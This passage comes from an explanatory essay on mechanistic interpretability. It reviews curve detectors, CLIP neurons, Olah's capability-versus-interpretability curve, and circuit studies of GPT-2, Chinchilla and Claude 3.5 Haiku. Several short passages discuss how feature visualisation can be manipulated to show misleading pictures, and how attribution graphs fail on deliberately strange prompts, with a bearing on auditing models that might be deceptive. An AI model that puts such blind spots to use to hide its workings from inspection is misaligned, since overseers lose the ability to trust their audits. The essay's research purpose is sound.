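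The team used the same kinds of test as for curves, with drawn patterns in place of drawn curves. They then examined the weights and found that all of these detectors take input from the same two groups of earlier neurons, one that responds to fine texture in general and one that responds to coarse texture. Each detector has positive weights from the first group on one side and from the second group on the other, and the detectors differ only in the angle of this arrangement. To check that the two groups were real, the team used a mathematical method that splits a table of weights into a few simple patterns. The resulting patterns responded to how fine a texture was but depended little on its angle.

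The detectors help the network find object boundaries, especially when the background is out of focus. Eight of the 20 next-layer neurons most strongly connected to them are involved in detecting boundaries.

These neurons were better evidence for optimism than the curves were. Nobody had been looking for them, so the researchers could not simply have found what they expected. The neurons confused the researchers at first, but the explanation turned out to be simple. Still, features with simple explanations are more likely to be published. The fifteen neurons show that people can understand some features they did not predict, but they are weak evidence of how many features have no short description.

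### The same features in other networks

The Circuits team found curve detectors in every serious image model they examined closely. High-low frequency detectors appeared in three other networks of different designs, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. In the networks that the team analysed further, these detectors again consisted of a fine-texture part and a coarse-texture part. Olah told 80,000 Hours that he found it most remarkable that the networks had learned the same connections as well as the same features.

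Universality would make interpretability much easier, since researchers could catalogue features once and recognise them in later models. Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table of visual features". If universality were mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society and "hope they stop changing every year".

The Circuits team called its evidence for universality, the idea that different networks learn the same features and connections, "anecdotal". Earlier researchers had found neurons in different networks whose activations rise and fall together, but a fur detector and a dog-body detector would also do this, even though they are different features. To establish universality, researchers would have to characterise several features carefully in many models and then show that the same weights connect them. By 2021 the team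 had done something like this for a couple of simple features in the early layers of networks trained on photographs.

### Neurons for Spider-Man

The most striking results came from CLIP, a newer model that OpenAI had announced two months earlier. It learned to match images with their captions instead of sorting them into fixed categories. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some neurons in CLIP's last layers respond to the same idea in different forms. One fires for a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether in costume or drawn. Another, which Olah described in his interview, responds to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Neuroscientists had found similar cells in people, including one that responds to photographs and sketches of the actress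 Halle Berry and to her written name.

OpenAI described most of the neurons in the version of CLIP it studied as "readily interpretable". Its researchers judged this using feature visualisation and the images that activate a neuron most strongly, two of the seven methods that Olah's team had used on curves. They had also begun to find problems this way. A neuron associated with the Middle East was also associated with terrorism, and another responded both to dark-skinned people and to gorillas. A finance neuron responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and the researchers got CLIP to label a picture of a dog as a piggy bank by making that neuron fire. They found that handwritten text in a photograph was often enough to fool the model.

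These were modest examples of Olah's mulligan, since inspection had revealed flaws that developers could then try to fix. CLIP also weakened the suspicion that the earlier results depended on a peculiarity of InceptionV1, because the same tools still worked on CLIP, a more general model trained on a different task.

The researchers could not explain everything in CLIP. The model could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even in which neighbourhood, but they looked for a San Francisco neuron and did not find one. The city also did not seem to break down into simpler concepts such as "California" and "city". They believed the information was somewhere in the activations, perhaps as a direction that combined many neurons or in some more complicated arrangement.

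### From photographs to everything else

Olah knew that all this evidence was about image models. Some people expected other kinds of model to be harder to interpret. He replied, in a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, that nobody in 2013 had foreseen this much progress even on image models.

The reply is about the people making predictions. It shows that confident pessimists had been wrong once and that a new pessimist should give a reason, but not that a language model resembles an image classifier in the ways that made the classifier easy to study. Olah's own history is also mixed evidence. He recalled that his first three years or so of studying the insides of networks involved many false starts, such as visualising very small networks. He then needed about two more years to work out how to use DeepDream, an early technique for making images from a network, as a scientific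 tool. He eventually succeeded, but progress took years even on image models, where it came first.

Image models are also easier to study than most other kinds. Researchers can change a picture gradually, as feature visualisation requires, whereas changing a sentence means swapping whole words. They can draw a curve at exactly 30 degrees and check whether a neuron responds more strongly to it than to one at 40, but nobody knows how to construct a similar scale for an intention to deceive. Decades of research on animal vision had also suggested what to look for and how to test it. These advantages made curves a good choice for persuading sceptics that meaningful features exist, but a poor sample for estimating how hard other features would be to understand.

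CLIP learned to connect images with language, and its late layers represented abstract ideas, whereas earlier image models had represented objects and shapes. It still did not plan or pursue goals.

Filan had objected that familiar concepts may still be hard to recover from a network's internals. For curves, this objection could be answered with the weights and the handmade copy, but it fits CLIP's San Francisco very well. The concept is familiar and the model evidently uses it, yet a capable team with full access to every weight could not find it. This was only one attempt at one concept, and it does not prove that the concept cannot be found. But Shah had hoped in 2019 that familiar concepts would also be accessible, and this one was hard to find even in one of the models that seemed to support him best.

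### How the three claims have fared

The claim about features has held up better than the team's habit of studying one neuron at a time. *Zoom In* allowed a feature to be a direction across many neurons, and later researchers found ways to search for such directions. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes a search of InceptionV1's early layers with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long list of features. The search filled gaps in the original family with curve detectors that months of work on ten neurons had missed, and it split some polysemantic neurons into purer parts. Researchers disagree about whether the method can do as much for large language models. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Shah, do not expect it to transform interpretability.

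Progress on circuits has come largely from automation. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) introduced a way to delete the connections that matter least to a chosen feature and draw circuit diagrams, like those in the Circuits articles, from what remains. Researchers have since applied similar methods to whole categories. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* looked for the connections that AlexNet, an older image classifier, needs for each of its 1,000 categories. Half of the categories needed no more than 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score. Andrade (2025) extracted a circuit for each category, and these circuits averaged 47.5% accuracy, compared with 52.3% for the full network.

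These results support the idea that a network contains small parts with identifiable functions. They fall short of Gabriel Goh's 2019 standard that a readable replacement should lose no accuracy. They also identify important connections without explaining what those connections compute, which Olah's team worked out by hand for curves. A few percent of AlexNet is still far too much for anyone to work through by hand.

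Universality has held up with the most qualifications. The early-layer findings still stand, but individual neurons match much less often in language models. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared small language models that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that only a few percent of neurons in one had a consistent counterpart in the others. This rules out the strong version of the claim, that researchers could catalogue neurons once and recognise them everywhere. A weaker version might still be true, since two models could represent the same feature as different mixtures of neurons.

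Feature visualisation proved less reliable than the early articles suggested. Cammarata and colleagues warned at the time that the image that most strongly activates a neuron might not represent what the neuron does at lower activations, and the CLIP team found that some neurons behave distinctly differently at medium and strong activations. In 2023 Robert Geirhos and colleagues built networks in which feature visualisation produced pictures of their choosing, unrelated to how the networks handled real photographs. They also found that ordinary networks process these synthetic images very differently from natural ones. These findings matter for any plan to inspect a model that might be deceptive.

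This criticism does not undermine the findings about curve detectors, because six other kinds of evidence support them. Most neurons were never studied as closely. Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. They reassured readers that anyone could grasp the basics of a new family in seconds from feature visualisations and example images, and they considered the two together strong evidence. The claim that most of CLIP's neurons were easy to interpret rested on the same two methods.

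## Did more capable models become easier to understand?

Olah thought that the image networks he had studied became easier to interpret as they got better at their task. He first drew this impression as a curve for a talk in about 2017, and *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* brought it to a wider audience in 2019. On the curve, interpretability falls, rises and then falls again as models get stronger.

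Simple models are easy to understand. Linear regression, for example, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so the weights show which inputs matter. Somewhat stronger models are much harder to understand. Olah thought this was because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts their task needs, so they rely on confused substitutes. A small network without room for a dog detector might use a mixture of fur texture, dark round spots and grass, which works on most photographs but doesn't match any human concept. A larger network can represent the dog itself, so Olah expected interpretability to rise again until the model performs about as well as a person. Beyond that point, he expected concepts that were still crisp but increasingly alien.

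The 2019 post supported the curve with only one comparison, that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. Olah later gave a longer list in a reply to the forum post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, whose title refers to the dip in his curve. He wrote that a digit classifier with no hidden layer is easy to understand and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. (3Blue1Brown's digit network, whose weights look nearly random, would also sit in the dip.) He considered larger convolutional networks for small images perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 easier still. He added that he had not collected these observations systematically and that people should not take the graph too seriously.

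The curve mattered for safety because it suggested that interpretability tools would work well on models about as capable as people. Hubinger concluded that the tools should be useful up to AGI, though perhaps not very far past it. He also suspected that the final decline applied only to people working alone, and that a person with help from AI might still be able to understand the more capable models.

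### Clearer neurons or clearer concepts

The curve could mean that individual neurons become easier to interpret, or that a model's concepts become clearer however it stores them. Olah's observations were largely about neurons, but his explanation was about concepts. A stronger model might have a clear concept of San Francisco but spread it over so many neurons that none of them means much on its own. The CLIP researchers considered this possibility, among others. The model's concepts would then have become clearer without its neurons becoming easier to interpret.

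Researchers can test neurons directly by checking whether people can tell what each one responds to. Concepts are harder to test because researchers first need a method for finding them, and a flaw in that method may cause a poor result.

Olah's reply also offered explanations other than capacity. Some models may overfit, memorising details of their training examples instead of learning features that apply to new ones. Stronger models may happen to have less superposition, so that each neuron carries fewer features. Or the trend may be limited to image models, perhaps only the ones he had studied. He suspected a mixture of several of these. If overfitting is the main cause, more varied training data should make a network easier to understand even if its size stays the same.

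### An experiment with a video game

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had already run an experiment of this kind in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), with Olah guiding the project. They studied a network that plays CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which a character dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end. The network takes in one small image at a time, chooses an action and estimates how likely it is to finish the level.

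The researchers looked for directions in a hidden layer that affected this estimate, and found some that corresponded to coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. To check the buzzsaw feature, they edited the weights to remove it. The agent then lost 12.76% of levels to buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while its other losses hardly changed. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network, it lost 32.20% of levels to them. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the researchers had not found.

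Nearly all the readable features were in one layer, the one that picks out objects. CoinRun's levels vary a lot in how they arrange objects, but their graphics and rules barely vary. Hilton and his co-authors therefore proposed the "diversity hypothesis", that a network usually forms readable features of a given kind, such as objects, when its training data varies enough in that respect, and not otherwise. A network trained on only a few levels can memorise them, so learning what a buzzsaw looks like in general would not help it.

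To test this, they trained networks of the same design on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two networks for each size of set. Two researchers judged whether eight features from each network were interpretable, without being told how many levels it had trained on. On average across judges and networks, they found 20% of the features interpretable at 100 levels, 14% at 1,000, 68% at 10,000 and 84% at 100,000. Over the same range, the share of unfamiliar levels that the networks could complete rose from about 63% to 99%.

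The judging was rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could also partly guess the number of levels from how smoothly a network's estimates changed, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues still considered their hypothesis "highly unproven".

Even so, the increase is large, and extra capacity cannot explain it because the networks were all the same size. The experiment is also the closest thing from this period to a test of Shah's 2019 argument that broad training forces a system to learn general features, which people also use. The results support his argument for features such as coins and buzzsaws. They don't show whether it would hold for something like deception, since a game as simple as CoinRun has nothing comparable.

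### Asking people about newer image models

The CoinRun networks became interpretable at roughly the point where they stopped memorising. Olah's curve also predicts that models keep getting easier to interpret as they approach human ability.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on nine image models. The smallest, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), had 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million. The researchers picked 84 neurons at random from each model. For each neuron, an online worker saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that had the opposite effect, then chose which of two new images would activate it more strongly. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

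Workers scored about 80% on all nine models when the examples were real photographs. Few of the differences between models were statistically significant, and the most modern designs did slightly worse than InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old. Examples made by feature visualisation helped less than photographs for every model, and tended to help least for the most accurate classifiers.

Even 80% overstates how well people understood the neurons, because the two new images came from the extreme ends of a neuron's range. Zimmermann and his co-authors repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme images, from around the 99th percentile. Scores fell sharply, and with feature visualisations the workers were close to guessing. They had learned what activates a neuron most strongly but had little idea how it behaves the rest of the time. Cammarata's curve detectors had a milder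 version of this problem, since many of their weak responses did not seem to involve curves.

Two CLIP models were a partial exception. Their later layers were clearly more readable than their earlier ones, which fits the Spider-Man neuron and its neighbours, but on average these models were no easier to read than the others. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that training on very large datasets might make late layers clearer at the expense of early ones.

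This result does not contradict what Olah saw in AlexNet, which was not among the nine models. Interpretability may well have improved between AlexNet and InceptionV1 and then stopped improving. The curve could fit a rise, a plateau or a fall if its defenders can choose where to place each model on it. For example, they could argue that the newer models might already be past the peak, because classifiers had reached roughly human accuracy on ImageNet by the mid-2010s.

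The test also had a flaw that nobody had measured at the time. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated it on two of the models, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each neuron's activation range, which carry almost no information about what it detects. Workers should have dropped to 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one model and 53.6% on the other, apparently because the remaining examples showed them what the neuron did not detect, so they could choose by elimination. The two models swapped ranks when their scores were measured against these baselines. Small differences in the 2023 scores therefore mean little, including the apparent decline in the newest models, but the corrected results are not evidence of improvement either.

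Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment assumes each feature belongs to a single neuron. It could therefore have missed clear concepts that a model spreads over many neurons. Colin and colleagues came closer to testing concepts by using sparse autoencoders to look for features across all the neurons of a model's last layer. They studied six vision transformers, which are image models with the same general design as modern language models. Two were "supervised" models, which learn from labelled categories. The other four were "foundation" models, which learn from captions or from images alone and serve as a starting point for many tasks.

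Participants studied examples of a feature and then clicked on the part of a new image where they thought it would appear. On a scale where chance is 50, the larger supervised model scored 86, while the four foundation models, all of similar size, scored between 71 and about 80. Other participants described the features in words, and the larger supervised model again did better than the foundation models. People were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, one of the foundation models, but those descriptions were nearly the least accurate. This raises some doubt about Olah's original observations, which rested on experts' impressions of what they could understand.

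Performance at classifying or segmenting images did not predict how interpretable the six models were. The correlations for both tasks were negative, but six models are too few to establish much. The supervised models may also have had an advantage, because they learned human categories directly and the researchers chose features that mattered for sorting photographs into such categories. Features that responded to a small, definite region of the image tended to be more interpretable. DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, was among the most interpretable of the foundation models and also among the most capable.

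Colin and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the foundation models have developed "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people, which would fit the curve. A more modest conclusion is that image models get clearer as they stop memorising, and that further scale then does little by itself to make them clearer. The results also limit the diversity hypothesis, because models trained on 400 million photographs were no easier to understand overall than those trained on one million.

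### Language models

The curve had come from image models. The forum post about the "valley" began with an exchange in which Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, told its author that he did not think the curve was correct for language models. He pointed out that the smallest image networks are very hard to interpret, while the smallest transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) are fairly easy.

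The post's author replied that the curve also starts high, so it was compatible with tiny transformers being easy to understand. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, might be near the bottom of the dip, and larger models would become easier to understand as they learned, for instance, that "cheese" and "fromage" are the same thing. But the author could not say where GPT-3 belonged on the curve, because it was already superhuman in some respects and far below people in others. This is a serious problem for the original forecast, because "human-level performance" is a reasonable label for a point on an axis when a model does one thing, but not when it does thousands of things at very different levels.

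Another commenter suggested measuring how much capability people understand instead of what share of the model they understand. Researchers may be able to explain nearly everything a one-layer transformer does, but it does very little. In a large model, they might explain far more but a smaller share of the whole. The curve might still hold on that measure, but this would do little to help an auditor who needs to know what is in the unexplained part.

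The largest test of neurons in language models, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4, then the company's best model, in place of human judges. GPT-4 read passages of text with a neuron's activation on each word and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Using only this explanation, it then predicted the neuron's activations on text, and the score measured how closely the predictions matched the real values.

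They applied this to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Most explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000, or about one in 300, reached 0.8, the level at which an explanation accounts for most of a neuron's strongest behaviour. When they tried models of different sizes, the technique worked poorly on the larger ones, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

This counts against the idea that neurons get clearer with scale, and more directly than the image studies do, because language models are what the forecasters ended up caring about. It is weak evidence about concepts, though, because the method allows only a short description of each neuron. A neuron that responds to five unrelated things will score badly even if all five are ordinary. Olah thought superposition was the main source of difficulty in language models. If so, we should expect low scores whether or not the underlying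 concepts are clear.

The scores also rose as the model writing the explanations became more capable, although GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those written by people. OpenAI raised the scores as well by changing how the neurons in the explained model compute their activations. The improvement from more capable explainers gives some support to Hubinger's guess that AI help would extend what people can understand, at least for describing neurons, but the neurons themselves did not become easier to understand.

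Evidence about the concepts in language models is thinner and somewhat more favourable to Olah. *SAIF* (2025), a study of how language models represent instructions such as a request to translate into French, compared models of different sizes in an appendix. With a list of about 16,000 features, a sparse autoencoder extracted almost nothing interpretable from a model with 2 billion parameters, but a list of 65,000 worked well. For two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, even the shortest list was enough. This fits the idea that larger models have clearer concepts, but the comparison covers only a few models and one kind of task, and the 2-billion-parameter model also became readable with a longer list. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how features affect each other, also suggested in 2025 that a larger model shares more of its features between languages than a smaller one,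 much as was hoped for "cheese" and "fromage" in the "valley" post.

The most systematic result comes from models designed to be interpretable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports on two types of language model, each with and without an added "concept module", over a thousandfold range of computing power. All four of its measures of interpretability improved with more computing power, and the module had only a small, fixed effect on how efficiently the models scaled. The researchers then used trends from the small models to forecast results for Steerling, a larger model with 8 billion parameters. Their forecast of its prediction error was close, but for interpretability they could predict only that the measures would stay within their natural ranges, which is a much weaker success.

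Steerling's designers chose these measures for their own architecture, and the model is far smaller than the largest language models of 2021. Still, the result fits Quintin Pope's claim that people could probably build capable systems that are much easier to understand. It is less relevant to Olah's forecast that ordinary training would produce clearer concepts without anyone aiming for them. Zimmermann et al. and Colin et al. both concluded from image models that developers who want interpretability will have to design for it.

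### Beyond human ability

Game-playing programs are the natural place to look for alien concepts, because they passed the best human players years ago. A commenter on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* asked where AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself, would sit on the curve. Olah said that he could offer only "wild speculation" without studying it. He assumed that it had concepts human players lack, and he hoped that people could still understand them with effort. He explained that the decline at the far end of the curve meant that such concepts would take more and more work to absorb, though they would remain extremely useful to anyone who did.

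He did not think this was unique to superhuman systems. He said that studying ordinary image classifiers had taught him more than he ever needed to know about telling dog breeds apart. On this account, an alien concept is a bit like an advanced idea in mathematics, which most people don't have but some could learn.

By the time of Filan's review, no evidence from Go supported this hope, although a few researchers had tried visualising the programs' internals. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues provided a better test by studying AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also taught itself chess. They searched its activations for directions that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones, and treated each direction as a candidate concept. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it and it seemed more characteristic of AlphaZero's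 games than of human games.

Four top grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then attempted new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. The researchers concluded that AlphaZero may encode chess knowledge that people lack, and that people can learn at least some of it.

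This answers Filan's complaint for chess, though not for Go, and it is the best evidence that people can understand at least some of what lies on the far side of Olah's curve. But the study had only four players, too few to show how large the effect is, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style of puzzle. Schut and colleagues also kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn, so they could not say how much of AlphaZero's knowledge humans would be unable to learn.

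The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, as they might from a strong opponent's games, and did not need definitions in words. They could also check what they had learned by analysing the moves. An overseer who found an unfamiliar concept inside a general-purpose model would have a harder time checking their understanding, because they would have no game to test it in.

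## Did detailed analysis scale from small circuits to large models?

In 2021, Olah worried most about the difference in size between the largest carefully understood circuit, which had about 50,000 parameters, and the largest language models. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is 3.5 million times as large as that circuit.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah described several ways to close the gap and gave numbers for two. Recurring patterns had simplified the curve circuit about 50-fold, and he said that having 1,000 people systematically audit important models "doesn't seem entirely crazy". Together these would shrink the gap by a factor of 50,000, leaving a factor of 70. If one person had needed three months for the original circuit, 1,000 people would need more than 17 years for GPT-3, even with the 50-fold simplification.

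Even this is generous, because the 50,000-parameter circuit was probably the curve circuit itself. If so, Olah's team had already used the 50-fold simplification to understand it, and counting that simplification only once leaves a factor of 3,500.

The calculation also assumes that the work grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which is doubtful. It might grow more slowly, because a large model may repeat the same patterns many times and auditors may not need to study all of it. For example, someone worried about manipulation could skip the part that recognises fruit. But the work might also grow faster, because the parts of a model interact. Ten features form 45 pairs and 1,000 features form 499,500, so a hundredfold increase in features means about 11,000 times as many pairs to check. Curves were also an unusually easy place to start. The factor of 70 shows how much two of Olah's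 ideas could help if everything went well, but it is a poor estimate of the work required.

### Clearer features and recurring patterns

Olah's simplest hope was that features would become clearer in larger models, so that each piece would take less work to analyze. The evidence on his predicted curve gave this little support for individual neurons. In February 2023, Olah told an audience of researchers in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah 2023) that transformers had a lot more superposition than vision models. He thought the value of mechanistic interpretability for safety would largely depend on solving that problem.

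Recurring patterns had a better record, at least in image models. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, explained where the simplification came from. The ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 are rotated copies of one another, and so are the simpler curve detectors that feed them. With ten detectors in each layer, there would be 100 pairs of neurons to study. But the connection between two detectors depends almost entirely on the angle between them. If T rotates both neurons by the same amount, then, at least approximately,

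W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where W(a → b) is the set of weights from a to b. A researcher therefore needs to understand only about ten cases, because the layout of the weights across the image rotates along with the detectors.

This kind of symmetry is most common in the early layers. In the middle layers of InceptionV1, rotated copies are less prominent and mirrored pairs, such as dog snouts facing left and right, are more common. A mirrored pair can at best halve the work of analysis. Olah and his co-authors had also picked some of their examples because the weights were especially clean. Language models pose a further problem because sentences have no obvious equivalent of rotating a picture. These models do have recurring parts, but the recurring parts saved a different kind of work.

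### A circuit in GPT-2

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a long list of numbers for each one. Each layer updates these lists by adding to their numbers. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each head's "attention pattern" determines how much it takes from each token. Blocks of neurons called MLPs process each token's list separately. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a score for every possible next token.

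The best-known circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be followed by "Mary", the name that appears only once.

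Their main technique was path patching. They ran the model on a sentence like this one, but along one chosen path through the network, they replaced a head's output with its output for a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If this sharply reduced the model's preference for Mary, the path mattered. They started from the heads that directly affect the answer and worked backwards.

The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that John appears twice. Others pass on John's position, which makes a third set, the "name movers", attend less to John. The name movers then copy the name they attend to most, which is Mary.

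Some of the heads that detect the repetition were induction heads, which researchers already knew from smaller transformers. When a token A that was earlier followed by B appears again, an induction head makes B a more likely next token. Wang and his co-authors recognised these heads by this behaviour, so the recurring pattern did help. But in this circuit the heads served a different purpose, marking where the first John was, so researchers who recognise a familiar head may still have to work out what it does in a new circuit.

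The team tested the circuit by replacing everything outside it with average activations. The full model's score for Mary was on average 3.56 higher than its score for John, and the circuit alone preserved 87% of that difference. That result is not very impressive, because a cruder circuit with fewer heads came even closer to the full model's score. In a more demanding test, the team removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether both changed in the same way. The circuit did well when they removed random heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most difficult combinations, they found some where the circuit and the full model differed by 3.09, nearly as much as the full model's original preference for Mary.

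One reason to expect such failures is that GPT-2 has backup heads. When the researchers disabled all the name movers, performance fell by only 5% because other heads began doing the same job. They suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused this. An auditor who identifies a mechanism and disables it may therefore find that the behaviour continues.

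The circuit had a practical use. It relies on detecting repeated names, so the team added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, and the model preferred John in 23% of cases, up from under 1%. But they admitted that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit. They also left the MLPs unexplained, although the model could not do the task when they disabled all the MLPs after the first layer.

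Olah predicted in 2021 that researchers would be able to find and explain circuits in language models, and by the end of 2022 they had. The 26 heads contain about 5 million weights, a hundred times as many as Olah's largest circuit. But unlike the explanation for curves, Wang and colleagues' explanation mostly covered what each head does, not its weights.

This resembles another of Olah's proposals for bridging the gap, which was to study larger structures in a network, as doctors study tissues as well as cells. He wanted researchers to understand the small parts first so that they could trust their conclusions about the large ones, but in language models they mostly started with the large parts. This is risky because heads, like neurons, can be polysemantic, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) pointed out. An explanation of a head's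 role in one task may be correct and still miss most of what the head does.

### A model 600 times larger

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shah, tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), they studied how it answers multiple-choice questions. This was a good test because the ability appeared only in the largest Chinchilla model, which chose the right letter 68% of the time on a standard test. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The researchers suspected that the gap arose because such questions are rare in training data, and that the task itself is not especially hard.

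They first calculated how much each of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs directly raised the score of the correct letter. Forty-five of these components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the team replaced the outputs of all 45 with those recorded on a question with a different answer, the model mostly gave that question's answer instead. Finding the important parts was therefore feasible in a model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small.

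Understanding those parts was harder. The team concentrated on the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. They guessed that these heads represent something like "the Nth item in a list". To test this, they reduced the information that determines where the heads attend to three dimensions, which caused no loss of performance on ordinary questions. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the performance it should have. It apparently represented position in a list to some extent, but also the particular letters A to D.

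The researchers wrote a short program describing the heads, but warned that its variable names were only roughly right. They expected the details to matter for unusual inputs, such as a question with its answers labelled 1, 2, C and D. They studied only how Chinchilla turns the correct answer into a letter, not how it determines which answer is correct.

These results suggest that size was only part of the problem. Calculations of the scale gap assume that a large model consists of millions of pieces, each as understandable as a curve detector. In Chinchilla, the researchers found the pieces fairly easily but could not find a clean description of what the pieces computed, even on a narrow task.

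### Tracing a single answer

Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in March 2025, break a model into smaller units than attention heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied them to an 18-layer research model and to the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic has not published Haiku's size, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap in scale this work closed.

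To build a graph, the researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLPs, because MLP neurons are often polysemantic. The substitute is a "cross-layer transcoder", a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It has up to 30 million features for Haiku, of which only about a hundred are active at each token. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training adjusts the features until their combined output is close to that of the original MLPs.

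The original model with this substitute in place is the "replacement model". For the research model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (The test used only prompts that the original model got right without being very confident, so it was harder than ordinary text.)

Since 50% is too low to rely on, the researchers then make a special version for each prompt they want to study. They add correction terms for whatever the transcoder got wrong, and keep the attention patterns fixed at the values they had in the original model. The result gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Fixing the attention patterns also makes the calculation much simpler, because the input to each feature becomes a sum of separate contributions. The contribution of one feature s to another feature t is

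A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is how active the first feature is and w(s → t) is the weight between them.

These contributions are the edges of the graph. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the correction terms and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program removes the nodes and edges that matter least to the answer. The smaller graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then read what remains, group similar features by hand, and test their interpretation by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model.

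In one example, the prompt introduced the invented "National Digital Analytics Group" and then opened a bracket with the letter N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, separate paths ran from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for producing each word's first letter to a feature for producing "DAG". Other features detected that the model was in the middle of an acronym.

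The graphs predicted real effects reasonably well. When the researchers removed a feature from the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with that feature's influence in the graph. But the responses of the special version and the original model diverged more in layers further from a change. The team reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that most of their published examples came from these successes.

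Explaining a quarter of the prompts is an achievement for a commercial language model, and no one could have drawn anything like these graphs for GPT-3 in 2021. But the researchers judged for themselves which explanations were satisfying, and an auditor would also have to examine the prompts that are hard to explain.

### What the graphs leave out

The largest omission comes from fixing the attention patterns. The graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and his co-authors tried the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph showed only that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, and not how an induction head found the token that had followed "Aunt" before. Older methods could explain this, so they acknowledged that their method might seem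 like a step backwards here.

The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature that was active on the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified that option. The researchers then found features that seemed to mark correct answers, but could only conjecture about the rest. The Chinchilla study had made more progress on part of this problem by examining attention heads directly. The two methods therefore miss different things, and moving to finer units did not simply add detail to earlier findings.

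The other major gap is the correction terms, which appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs and no interpretation. In one test, Claude refused a request for malicious code written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were correction terms, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful. The transcoder had been trained on ordinary text and probably worked poorly on such strange input. This is a serious weakness for safety, because people who try to misuse a model often write strange prompts on purpose.

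A graph also shows only active features, but sometimes the important fact is that a feature is inactive. Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, which other features suppress when it recognises the subject. To explain why Claude invents facts about an unfamiliar person, researchers have to find out what kept the "can't answer" features inactive, and a standard graph leaves those features out. The team got around this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", which worked because they already suspected what to look for.

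Finally, the graphs take considerable effort to read, and the features are often more specific than the concepts people have in mind. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A larger transcoder can make this mismatch worse, because its features tend to be more specific.

### Models with fewer connections

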